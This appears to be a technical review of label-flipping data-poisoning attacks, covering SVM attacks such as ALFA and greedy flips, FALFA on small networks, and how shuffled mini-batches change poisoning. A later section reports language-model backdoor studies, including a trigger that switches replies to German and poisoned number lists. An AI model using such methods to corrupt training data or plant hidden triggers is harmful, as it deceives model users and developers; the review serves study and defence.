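# Label-flipping attacks on deep networks trained with mini-batches: why older methods fail and how they have been adapted

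## How mini-batch training works and what a label-flipping attacker can do

A label-flipping attack is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. The attacker changes the labels on some training examples, such as labelling a picture of a truck "deer", but leaves the pictures unchanged. The victim then trains a model on this data as usual. Early methods for choosing which labels to change were designed for models such as the support vector machine, which separates two classes with one boundary and whose training has a single best solution. Training a deep network, which passes an input through many layers of adjustable weights, has no single best solution, and the final weights depend on the random starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive.

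Mini-batch training makes it harder for an attacker to calculate in advance which wrong labels will harm a deep network most. Whether wrong labels harm the network at all is a separate question.

### A training run, step by step

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of $K$ classes. Its weights are $\theta$, and $p_y(x;\theta)$ is the probability it assigns to class $y$. The usual measure of error on one example is the cross-entropy loss, $\ell(\theta;x,y)=-\log p_y(x;\theta)$. The loss is about 0.1 when the labelled class gets probability 0.9 and about 4.6 when it gets 0.01. The formula uses the recorded label, not the true one, so a confident, correct prediction has a large loss when the recorded label is wrong.

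The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is slow and takes a great deal of memory, as Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) note in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, so practitioners estimate it from a small random group of examples, the mini-batch. With $B_t$ for the mini-batch at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, the update is

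$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t;x_i,y_i).$$

This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Common variants such as momentum and Adam also use earlier updates, but each step begins with the gradient on one mini-batch.

An epoch is one pass through the training set. The training software usually shuffles the examples before each epoch and splits them into mini-batches, so each example appears once per epoch, grouped with different examples each time. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) give a typical setup, in which a ResNet-32 (a mid-sized image network) is trained for 200 epochs with mini-batches of 256 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. That makes 196 updates per epoch and about 39,000 in total, and each mislabelled image contributes to 200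 of them.

Random sampling justifies using the mini-batch gradient in place of the full gradient. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that the two are equal on average under uniform sampling, although the gradient of a single batch can be far from the full gradient. They add that engineers rarely test or enforce this randomness.

### Relabelling, injecting and counting flips

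A label flip replaces an example's correct label with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. Papers use the term for two different operations. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) let the attacker relabel examples already in the training set. Jagielski and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add examples, by taking inputs from separate data of the same kind, labelling them wrongly and getting them into the victim's training set.

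Relabelling an example in place adds a wrong example and removes a right one, whereas injection only adds a wrong one. If a group of inputs has 100 training examples, relabelling 50 of them leaves 50 correct labels and 50 wrong ones. Injecting 50 leaves 100 correct and 50 wrong, and the attacker would have to inject 100 to make the numbers equal. Relabelling a given number of points is therefore not equivalent to injecting the same number. Jagielski and colleagues also tested attacks with twice as many poisoned points as the group had members, which is impossible in place. Yet Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, list both papers together as attacks in which the adversary may only change labels. They also observe that changing existing points typically requires administrative access to the system. That seems right for a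 finished dataset, but an annotator who supplies the original label needs no such access.

When there are more than two classes, the attacker must also choose which wrong label to assign. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic flip as a random draw from the other classes. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a paper on defending distributed training, describes a common variant that changes every label of one source class to one target class. An optimised attack may choose each example and its new label individually. *PACOL* (2023), which concerns models that learn from a stream of tasks, distinguishes such optimised flips from random ones. Randomly flipping the same number of labels is the natural control for any optimised attack, because the difference in effect shows how much the optimisation adds.

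The flipping budget is the largest number or share of labels the attacker may change. Xiao and colleagues set it in advance at $L$ labels and count every flip equally. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the same kind of limit, $r$ of $n$ labels, but for defense, to find the largest number of flips that leaves a given prediction unchanged. Dey and Islam allow 1,500 flips out of 50,000, or 3%.

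Attack budgets are harder to compare when the attacker acts during training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses two numbers: the share $k$ of each batch that the attacker can reach, and the share $b$ of those reachable labels that they may change. The corrupted share of the batch is therefore at most $kb$. In a batch of 64, the attacker may flip 3 labels chosen from 32 if $k=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, or 3 chosen from 6 if $k=0.1$ and $b=0.5$. The limit also applies to each batch separately, so an attacker held to 5% of each batch can mislabel different examples each time. Over many epochs, far more than 5% of the training set may be mislabeled at some point, which makes this budget much more generous than 5% fixed before training.

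### Three aims and their yardsticks

An availability attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. Researchers measure its effect by the drop in accuracy on a clean test set, compared with a model trained on the correct labels. A single run is weak evidence because starting weights and shuffling vary; El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi average over six runs. Papers also use the term "availability" differently. Shumailov and colleagues classify lost accuracy under "integrity" and use "availability" only for attacks that slow training, whereas Zhao and colleagues, like most of the poisoning literature, use "availability" for general damage.

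A subpopulation attack aims at errors on one class or group of inputs only. Jagielski and colleagues measure it with a pair of quantities. For a group $G$, the target damage is

$$\Pr[f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\neq y\mid x\in G]-\Pr[f_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y\mid x\in G],$$

the rise in the error rate inside the group. Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside it. A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage, both measured on test examples that the attacker has not seen. If $G$ shrinks to one input, the attack becomes what the literature calls a targeted attack; if $G$ covers everything, it is an availability attack.

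The reported damage depends a good deal on the choice of group, and headline figures like the following describe the groups easiest to attack. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model that predicts income from demographic data, using as many poisoned points as the group had members. They found target damage of 0.467 for the worst-hit group but 0.148 across the ten worst-hit groups.

A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, score it by clean test accuracy (CTA) and poison test accuracy (PTA):

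$$\mathrm{CTA}=\Pr[f(x)=y],\qquad \mathrm{PTA}=\Pr[f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}],$$

where $T$ adds the trigger to an image. The attacker wants both to be high, since a model that fails on ordinary images would give the attack away. PTA needs a baseline, however. Dey and Islam, who count it only over images of the source class, trained models on entirely correct labels and found that 0.1% of triggered trucks came out as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs came out as cats. A clean network confuses dogs with cats anyway. A PTA of 6% is sixty times the background rate for the trucks and no attack at all for the dogs.

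### Routes, timing and knowledge

Crowd-sourced annotation gives an attacker the most obvious way to flip labels. Jha and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, for which paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled more than 14 million images by hand. The workers are anonymous and honest labels are noisy, so a colluding group can submit wrong labels without standing out. These labels are flipped in place, meaning that the wrong label is the only one the image ever gets.

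Labels may also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a user trains a "student" network on the predictions of a "teacher" shared by someone else. The user supplies the images, but the teacher's owner controls the labels, which can be soft labels that give a probability for each class. Passing on a backdoor this way takes more than an ordinary backdoored teacher. When Jha and colleagues distilled one with a PTA of 99.8%, the student's PTA was only 0.2%, because the student never saw the trigger.

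An older way to flip labels is through user feedback. Xiao and colleagues cite collaborative spam filters, where an attacker with an ordinary email account can mislabel their own messages. In their mathematical model, the attacker is stronger and may flip any $L$ labels in the training set.

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that a malicious participant plausibly controls their inputs, labels and updates, but sees only a small part of the training data. *AntiFLipper* limits the attacker to changing the labels on their local data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also allow only label changes, so their attacker cannot change inputs, add or delete examples, or tamper directly with gradients. They impose this limit to find out how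 much damage an attacker can still do.

An attacker inside the data loader, which fetches examples and assembles the batches, can choose which examples the model trains on next without changing any labels. Shumailov and colleagues consider this kind of attacker, whose malicious code could be in the operating system, the disk, the sampling software or the distributed storage.

These routes also differ in timing. A fixed-set attacker chooses all flips before training and cannot revise them, while a per-round attacker sees the current model and chooses again for each update or epoch. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi list compromised labelling tools, insiders at data providers and manipulated crowd work among the realistic settings for label-only attacks. However, a crowd worker normally labels an image once and never sees the model. Of the routes they name, collaborative training comes closest to allowing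 a per-round attack, because participants receive versions of the shared model.

| Work | What the attacker alters | When | Assumed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Labels in place | Before training | The learning algorithm and all the training data |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Adds mislabelled examples | Before training | Similar data, the loss and, in most tests, the architecture; not the training set |
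| Jha and colleagues | Labels in place | Before training | Training images and architecture, with both relaxed in some tests |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Labels in place, within a share of each batch | Every round | Current weights and gradients |
| Shumailov and colleagues | Order or contents of batches; no labels | During training | Either the model itself or only the batches that pass through |

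Surveys sort assumptions about the attacker's knowledge into white-box (full knowledge), grey-box (partial) and black-box (no inside access). Zhao and colleagues define white-box knowledge as the architecture, the parameters and the training set. Including the parameters is odd for a fixed-set attacker, because the victim's model has not been trained yet. The attacker can work out a support vector machine's parameters from the data and the algorithm, but for a deep network would also need the starting weights and the shuffling order, which the victim's software normally draws at random.

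Attackers instead train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one they cannot see. In Jha and colleagues' attack, the attacker can train several surrogates, each with its own starting weights and batch order. In Shumailov and colleagues' black-box attack, the attacker trains a surrogate alongside the victim's model on the same batches. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that a per-round attacker without access to the current weights could use a surrogate, but they only discuss the idea and expect it to weaken the attack.

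### The bilevel problem

All of this fits into one optimisation problem. Let $y$ be the correct labels, $\tilde y$ the labels the attacker hands over, $m$ the budget and $S$ a score for the attacker's aim. The fixed-set attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\tilde y}\; S\big(\theta(\tilde y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\tilde y)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,\tilde y_i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\tilde y_i\neq y_i]\le m.$$

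The problem is bilevel because one optimisation is nested inside another. In the inner one, the victim, unaware of the attack, fits the weights to the labels it receives. In the outer one, the attacker chooses the set of labels whose resulting model has the best score $S$. For an availability attack, $S$ is the error on clean data; for a backdoor, Jha and colleagues use PTA plus a weighted CTA. With injected flips, the inner sum gains up to $m$ extra terms and the original labels stay unchanged.

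An attacker can't feasibly find the best labels to flip by trying every option. There are at least 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and give each a wrong label, and evaluating each one requires training a network. Even for support vector machines the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so Xiao and colleagues used heuristics.

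Goldblum and colleagues treat data poisoning in general as a problem of this form, and note that the early attacks on classical models required solving the inner level exactly. For a deep network, the inner line is an idealisation. The victim applies the update rule for a set number of steps and stops without finding a minimum, and the final weights depend on $\tilde y$, the starting weights and every shuffle during training. The same flips can therefore score differently in two runs, and a fixed-set attacker who cannot see the victim's random draws can at best look for labels that score well on average.

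## How flips are chosen when the model has a single best fit

For a support vector machine (SVM), the inner line of the bilevel problem is accurate. Training looks for a function $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ whose sign gives the class, with labels written as $-1$ and $+1$, by solving

$$\min_{w,b}\;\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)+\tfrac12\|w\|^2 .$$

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the example moves towards and past it. The second term, the regulariser, penalises large weights, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

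Both terms are convex, which means that on a straight line between any two settings of the weights, the objective never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends. The regulariser is also strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction of $w$. If two different values of $w$ were both best, their midpoint would have a lower objective than either, which is impossible. So there is one best $w$. (The offset $b$ is outside the regulariser and can have ties in rare cases.)

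A solver run to convergence reaches this $w$ from any starting weights and any data order. Each set of flipped labels therefore gives one model and one score, which the attacker can find by retraining once. If one candidate flip raises the error slightly more than another, the difference is due to the flips rather than chance.

### A worked example with six points

Suppose there are six training inputs, $-5,-2,-1,1,3,4$, with label $-1$ for negative inputs and $+1$ for positive ones, and the attacker may flip one label. To keep the arithmetic short, the model here minimises a squared loss, $\sum_i (wx_i+b-y_i)^2+4w^2$, which is also convex with one minimiser. Because the inputs sum to zero, the solution is $b=\frac16\sum_i y_i$ and $w=\frac1{60}\sum_i x_iy_i$. With correct labels, $w=0.267$ and $b=0$, so the boundary is correctly at 0.

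The last column below gives the error on test inputs spread evenly between $-6$ and $6$.

| Flipped point | $w$ | $b$ | Boundary | Original points misclassified | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.267 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| −5 | 0.100 | 0.333 | −3.33 | 2 of 6 | 27.8% |
| −2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | −1.67 | 1 of 6 | 13.9% |
| −1 | 0.233 | 0.333 | −1.43 | 1 of 6 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 0.233 | −0.333 | 1.43 | 1 of 6 | 11.9% |
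| 3 | 0.167 | −0.333 | 2.00 | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.133 | −0.333 | 2.50 | 1 of 6 | 20.8% |

Flipping the point at $-5$ does the most damage, more than twice as much as flipping a point next to the boundary. The retrained model still classifies $-5$ as negative, despite its new label, but misclassifies $-2$ and $-1$.

With a budget of two flips, the attacker can't just add up these scores. Flipping $-5$ and $-2$ moves the boundary out to $-20$, so the model classifies every test input as positive and gets half of them wrong. Flipping $-5$ and $4$ makes $w$ negative, and the model gets every test input wrong. To be sure of finding the best set, an attacker would in principle have to test every set.

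### Alternating between flips and retraining

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied this kind of attacker in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), with spam filtering and intrusion detection in mind. Their attacker uses a heuristic to search for the label flips that most increase error on a separate validation set. They also proposed making the SVM more robust by correcting its kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples that it uses.

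The next step came from Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. (All three later joined Biggio to write the paper on label contamination discussed above.) They replaced the bilevel problem with a single minimisation. Let $f_S$ be the SVM trained on the correct labels, $V$ the hinge loss, and $q_i$ equal to 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise. Their method, ALFA, looks for flips $q$ and a new SVM $f$ that minimise

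$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-q_i)\big(V(y_i,f(x_i))-V(y_i,f_S(x_i))\big)+q_i\big(V(-y_i,f(x_i))-V(-y_i,f_S(x_i))\big)\Big]+\tfrac12\|w\|^2$$

within the flipping budget. In words, the attacker wants labels that the clean SVM fits badly but a new SVM can fit well. Test error appears nowhere in this formula. The reasoning is that a model which fits such labels will have a high loss on the original labels, and therefore on test data too.

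ALFA first trains the clean SVM and records each example's loss under both labels. It then alternates between choosing flips with $f$ fixed and retraining the SVM on the new labels with $q$ fixed. The objective is linear in $q$ when $f$ is fixed, so a linear program finds the best flips if each $q_i$ may take any value between 0 and 1. Neither step can raise the objective, and the process usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds. It may not find the best set of flips, because the problem is not convex in $q$ and $f$ together, even though each retraining is convex.

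When every flip counts equally towards the attacker's limit, as in the paper's experiments, the linear program simply ranks the examples and selects the top ones. In the first round, ALFA sets all the new losses to zero, so correctly classified examples far from the boundary rank highest. ALFA differs from simply flipping the furthest points first only in later rounds, which take the retrained model into account.

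How much those rounds help depends on the type of SVM. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of labels an attacker must flip to raise test error to 50% (random guessing) on ten data sets with 200 training examples each. For SVMs with a curved boundary (a radial basis function kernel), ALFA needed between 2.2% and 22.3% of labels, compared with 6.6% to 41.8% for random flips, and it beat the furthest-first rule on all ten data sets. For linear SVMs, ALFA needed fewer flips than furthest-first on five data sets, more on four and the same number on one. The linear results don't fit the paper's claim that ALFA needs fewer flips with both kinds of SVM, and they suggest that furthest-first captures most of the benefit for linear models.

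With many flips, furthest-first pushed the error above 50% on some data sets, while ALFA kept it near 50%. An error above 50% weakens the attack, because the defender can reverse the model's answers to make it useful again. The error also exceeds 50% in the six-point example when the attacker flips $-5$ and $4$.

The results also show that robustness to random errors is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker. On an artificial data set with 100 training points, 20 random flips hardly changed the SVM's error, while 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised it from 3.2% to 32.4%. The corrected SVM from the 2011 paper also withstood random flips, but ALFA still seriously degraded its performance.

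### Greedy selection, and a defence by relabelling

ALFA uses the training loss in place of the attacker's real aim. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) keeps the real aim and simplifies the search. Its attacker flips one label, retrains the model, measures the loss on a clean validation set and restores the label. After trying every training example, the attacker keeps the flip that raises the loss most and repeats the process with the remaining labels until the budget runs out. The table above shows the first round of this procedure, with test error as the score. Early flips stay in place, so the method can miss two flips that do harm only when combined.

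The victim is a linear classifier trained with hinge loss on sets of 100 points. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the average test error to 2.8 times its clean value on a breast cancer data set, 6.0 times on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and 4.5 times on spam emails. Paudice and colleagues do not report results for random flips, so it is hard to tell how much of this damage comes from choosing the flips greedily.

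They trained the classifier with SGD for 100 epochs, so training still involves some randomness. Convexity limits its effect, since different runs cannot end up in separate local minima. The fit is not quite unique, though, because the retraining step in their algorithm has no regulariser, and without one several sets of weights can share the lowest loss.

The defence in the same paper relies on harmful flips tending to be far from the boundary. An aggressive attacker flips points there, and the neighbours of such a point mostly have the correct label. The defender therefore finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training example and gives the example their most common label if that label's share of the neighbours is at least a threshold $\eta$. The main experiments used $\eta=0.5$. With two classes, the most common label always reaches that share, so every example takes the majority label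 of its neighbours.

With 20% of labels flipped, the defence brought the error back to about its clean level on the cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. It slightly raised the error when there was no attack, probably because it relabelled some correctly labelled points where the classes overlap. A larger $k$ worked better when more labels were flipped, and the defender needs a small trusted validation set to choose it. The defence should fail where the attacker flips most of a neighbourhood, because the vote then favours the wrong label. Paudice and colleagues left attackers who avoid detection or coordinate their flips to future work.

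### The same scheme on a small neural network

The alternating scheme can run on a neural network, although the argument for a single best fit no longer applies. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, did this with a method called FALFA. They work with two classes, now written 0 and 1, and use the fact that the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. Let $p_i$ be the probability of class 1 from a network trained on the correct labels, and $p'_i$ the same probability after retraining on the current flips. Apart from terms that don't depend on the new labels $\tilde y$, the poisoned network's loss minus the clean network's loss is

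$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\tilde y_i,\qquad c_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{p'_i}{1-p'_i}.$$

The attacker again solves a linear program to minimize this sum. Suppose an example's correct label is 0 and retraining has raised its probability of class 1 from 0.01 to 0.3. Then $c_i=-3.7$, and the example is a strong candidate for a flip. If the probability had stayed at 0.01, $c_i$ would be zero and flipping the label would not lower the sum.

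FALFA starts with random flips, then repeatedly retrains the network, computes the $c_i$ and chooses new flips until the labels stop changing, which took two rounds on average. Each new set of flips therefore favours examples that the previous set has already pushed towards the wrong class. Different starting weights would change the $p'_i$ and might change the chosen flips, but the algorithm does not average over such runs.

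Even so, FALFA worked on small networks. Chang and colleagues tested it on networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each, trained with SGD on mini-batches of 128. They used ten tabular data sets (rows of measurements, not images) with 455 to 1,600 training examples. At a 10% flipping budget, FALFA lowered test accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for random flips. The drop was 11.6 points on speech sounds but only 2.3 on a yeast data set, where the spread over five runs was 4.6.

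This is decent evidence that mini-batch training alone does not make calculated flips useless. But the setting is easy. Training takes at most 13 updates per epoch, compared with 196 in the CIFAR-10 set-up described earlier, and the setting is small enough for the attacker to retrain the whole network in seconds.

FALFA's advantage over ALFA is mostly speed. On the slowest data set, FALFA took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406. ALFA's average damage was 7.4 points, almost the same as FALFA's, but the two attacks may not have been tested on the same victim model, because the paper pairs ALFA with an SVM and FALFA with the network. Chang and colleagues also describe the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues as an attack on neural networks, but Paudice and colleagues tested it only on a linear classifier.

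They also point out that random flips may alert the user by lowering accuracy on both the training labels and the test set. Optimised flips form a pattern that the model can fit, so accuracy on the poisoned training labels can stay high, or even rise, while test accuracy falls.

### A convergence guarantee for convex models

None of these methods has a proof that the attack succeeds. Suya and colleagues give one for convex models, but their attacker is stronger and can add new points with any inputs and labels. The attacker first picks a target model $\theta_p$ that behaves as desired. The attacker then repeatedly trains a model on the clean data plus the poison so far, finds the point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under $\theta_p$, and adds that point to the poison.

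Suya and colleagues measure how far a model $\theta$ is from the target by the largest such gap, $\max_{x,y}\,[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)]$. Their theorem says that within $T$ steps the loop produces a model whose distance from the target is at most

$$\epsilon=\frac{\alpha(T)+L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta_c;D_c)}{\gamma T}.$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the clean model, $L(\cdot\,;D_c)$ is the total loss on the clean data, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant for the given task and target (not the $\gamma$ of the SVM). The term $\alpha(T)$ bounds the regret, the extra loss from choosing a model before each new point arrives rather than after seeing all of them. When the loss is convex with bounded slope and the regulariser is strongly convex, $\alpha(T)$ grows only like $\log T$, so the distance shrinks like $\log T/T$. (The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, one over the square root of the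 number of points. The full proof also has an extra regulariser term in the numerator, but it does not grow with $T$ and leaves the rate unchanged.)

The proof treats each retraining as a move in a repeated game, in which the learner always picks the model that best fits the points so far. This requires the learner to find the exact minimum each time. Under this bound, the attacker needs fewer points when the target model has a lower loss on clean data.

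A label-flipping attacker has less freedom than one who can optimise the inputs, because flipping is limited to real examples, and the most useful point may not be among them. Suya and colleagues compared the two attacks on a linear SVM for the MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 clean training images. To reach 5% test error, a label-flipping attack from earlier work had to inject 6,510 mislabelled images, about half the size of the clean set, while their own attack needed 1,737 optimised points. To reach 15% error, the attacks needed 10,825 and 6,192 points respectively. The flips were chosen by a heuristic, not by ALFA or a greedy search, so part of the gap may come from poorly chosen flips rather than the limits of flipping itself.

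The gap between optimised points and random label flips can be much smaller when the target is a compact group. On income data, Suya and colleagues attacked three groups of low earners, all of whom the clean SVM classified correctly. Between 1,179 and 1,268 optimised points reduced accuracy on each group to 0%. The same number of random flips within the group left accuracy at 2.8%, 15.5% and 31.4%. They suggest the gap is small because mislabelled members of a small group lie close to the people the attacker wants misclassified, and because most of the features take only two values, which leaves little room to optimise the inputs. They also ran some trials on neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

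### The cost of searching and retraining

Xiao and colleagues tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 training examples by exhaustive search, which would have required checking more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations. They gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation, so nobody knows how close ALFA's flips come to the best possible ones, even for a problem of this size.

Greedy search needs far less computation but still retrains the model once for every candidate flip at each step. Choosing $p$ flips from $n$ examples takes $pn-p(p-1)/2$ retrainings, or 1,810 for the 20 flips and 100 examples used by Paudice and colleagues. That is feasible for a linear classifier. Choosing 1,500 flips among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with nine wrong labels to try for each, would take about 665 million training runs, including 450,000 for the first flip.

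Retraining limits attacks on simple models too. Suya and colleagues ran an earlier SVM attack that constructs its poisoning points one at a time. It took three days on the MNIST digits, even though they added 100 copies of each point to save work. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on linear classifiers that never retrains the victim and doesn't need its training data. It constructs inputs that look typical of one class and labels them as another. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did about as much damage as bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim's regularisation was weak.

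ALFA and FALFA avoid most of the computation by retraining only a few times and using each retrained model to rank all the examples. However, they never measure how an individual flip affects test error. Attacks that target the victim's final error on a large network need a substitute for retraining that takes less computation and, ideally, is differentiable.

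## What shuffled mini-batches change, and what they leave unchanged

Any substitute for retraining has to predict how a wrong label affects a network trained on shuffled mini-batches. A common intuition is that the effect is very small because the batches dilute the flipped labels. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, 500 of them with flipped labels, and the network is trained in batches of 125. Each epoch has 400 batches, with an average of 1.25 flipped labels per batch. The chance that a batch has none is about $0.99^{125}$, or 28%, so about 114 of the 400 updates in a typical epoch use only correct labels.

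### Does batching dilute the poison?

Those clean updates don't weaken the attack on average, because other batches hold more than their share of flips. About 36% of batches hold one flip, 23% hold two and 13% hold three or more. The network still trains on every flip once per epoch. Each flip supplies 1/125 of the terms in its batch's gradient, compared with 1/50,000 in a full-batch update, so it has 400 times the weight but in only one of the epoch's 400 updates.

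Batching does add variance. Suppose each flip changes its example's gradient by the same vector $d$, so that $k$ flips in a batch of 125 shift the batch gradient by $kd/125$. At fixed weights, this shift has a mean of $0.01d$, equal to the shift in the full gradient, and a standard deviation of $0.0089d$. With batches of 1,000, the mean is the same and the standard deviation falls to $0.0031d$. In practice, the weights change from one update to the next. *The Impact of the Mini-batch Size on the Variance of Gradients* (2020) conjectures that the variance still falls as batches grow, and derives this for linear networks with large enough batches.

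Correctly labelled examples with similar inputs weaken the effect of a flipped label, because their gradients oppose the flipped example's. They would weaken it just as much in full-batch training.

The most direct experiments on dilution concern backdoors in language models, not label flips. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). The number of poisoned examples the model had seen mattered most. Packing more poison into each batch raised the number needed, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned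 data. Label flips differ from these backdoors in that correct labels on similar images contradict a flip, whereas clean text rarely contains the trigger and so hardly contradicts the poison.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence for dilution. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 100,000 clean number lists and 500 poisoned ones. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the poisoned lists in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model replied in German to prompts containing that name. The model never did so with batches of 16, 32 or 64. With batches of 128, the rate of German answers peaked at 30% in one run and stayed at 0% in the other two. With batches of 256, it peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%. The smaller batches failed even though they allowed more updates.

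This threshold seems to apply when an attack has barely enough poison. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even when a batch held only 0.48 poisoned lists on average. The optimiser may also matter. The averaging argument applies to gradients, but Clarke and colleagues used AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the steps need not average out in the same way. They did not test whether this explains the threshold.

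Their experiment with handwritten digits is closer to label flipping, and in it extra clean data made the attack stronger. They trained a small network on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%. A plausible reason is that the network learned from the clean digits to associate the label 7 with the patch and not with the digit's shape.

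### What one flip does to the gradient

Counting flips also understates their pull on the weights. The simplest case is softmax regression, a one-layer classifier that computes a score for each class, $z=Wx$, and converts the scores to probabilities $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $W$, which El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also use to derive their attack, is $(p-e_y)x^\top$. Flipping the label from $y$ to $c$ changes the summed gradient by

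$$(p-e_c)x^\top-(p-e_y)x^\top=(e_y-e_c)x^\top .$$

The probabilities cancel, so the change is the same at every stage of training, and the attacker can calculate it before training starts. Since training steps go against the gradient, the flip lowers the score of class $y$ and raises that of class $c$ for inputs similar to $x$.

The change is constant, but its size relative to the other gradients varies with the model's confidence. Suppose there are three classes, all inputs have the same length, and the model gives each example's true class a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The vector $p-e$ has length 0.12 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one, so a mislabelled example's gradient is about 11 times as long. If the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.005, the lengths are 0.012 and 1.40. In a batch of 125 with an average of 1.25 flips, the flips then make up 1% of the examples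 but just over half of the total length of the individual gradients. This imbalance lasts only until the model starts to fit the wrong labels.

In a deep network, the scores depend on the weights through many layers. The Jacobian $J(x;\theta)$ is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every weight, and the flip changes the summed gradient by

$$J(x;\theta)^\top(e_y-e_c)=\nabla_\theta\big[z_y(x;\theta)-z_c(x;\theta)\big].$$

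The probabilities cancel again, but the Jacobian depends on the current weights. For example, a network with two weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, might have the score difference $z_y-z_c=\alpha\beta x$. At $x=1$, the flip changes the gradient by $(\beta,\alpha)$, which is $(0.1,\,1)$ if the weights are $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,0.1)$ if they are $(0.1,\,1)$. Both settings compute the same function, yet the two gradient changes are 79 degrees apart.

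A flip chosen for its push on one set of weights can therefore go stale as training proceeds. To find its effect on the final model, the attacker has to add up its pushes over the whole run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, do this for the effect of giving a training example less weight, and the same steps work for a label. Let $s$ move the label of example $k$ gradually from $y$ (at $s=0$) to $c$ (at $s=1$), and let $D_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change with $s$, starting from $s=0$. Then

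$$D_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,D_t-\frac{\eta}{|B_t|}\,\mathbf 1[k\in B_t]\;J(x_k;\theta_t)^\top(e_y-e_c),$$

where $H_t$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the batch loss and describes its curvature. The last term adds a new push whenever the example is in the batch. The term before it carries the earlier pushes forward and reshapes them.

Each later step multiplies an old push by $1-\eta\lambda$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$, 0.5% of the push remains after 50 steps if $\lambda=1$, and 99.5% if $\lambda=0.001$. Unlike a convex loss, a deep network's loss can also curve downwards, which makes $\lambda$ negative, and then the push grows.

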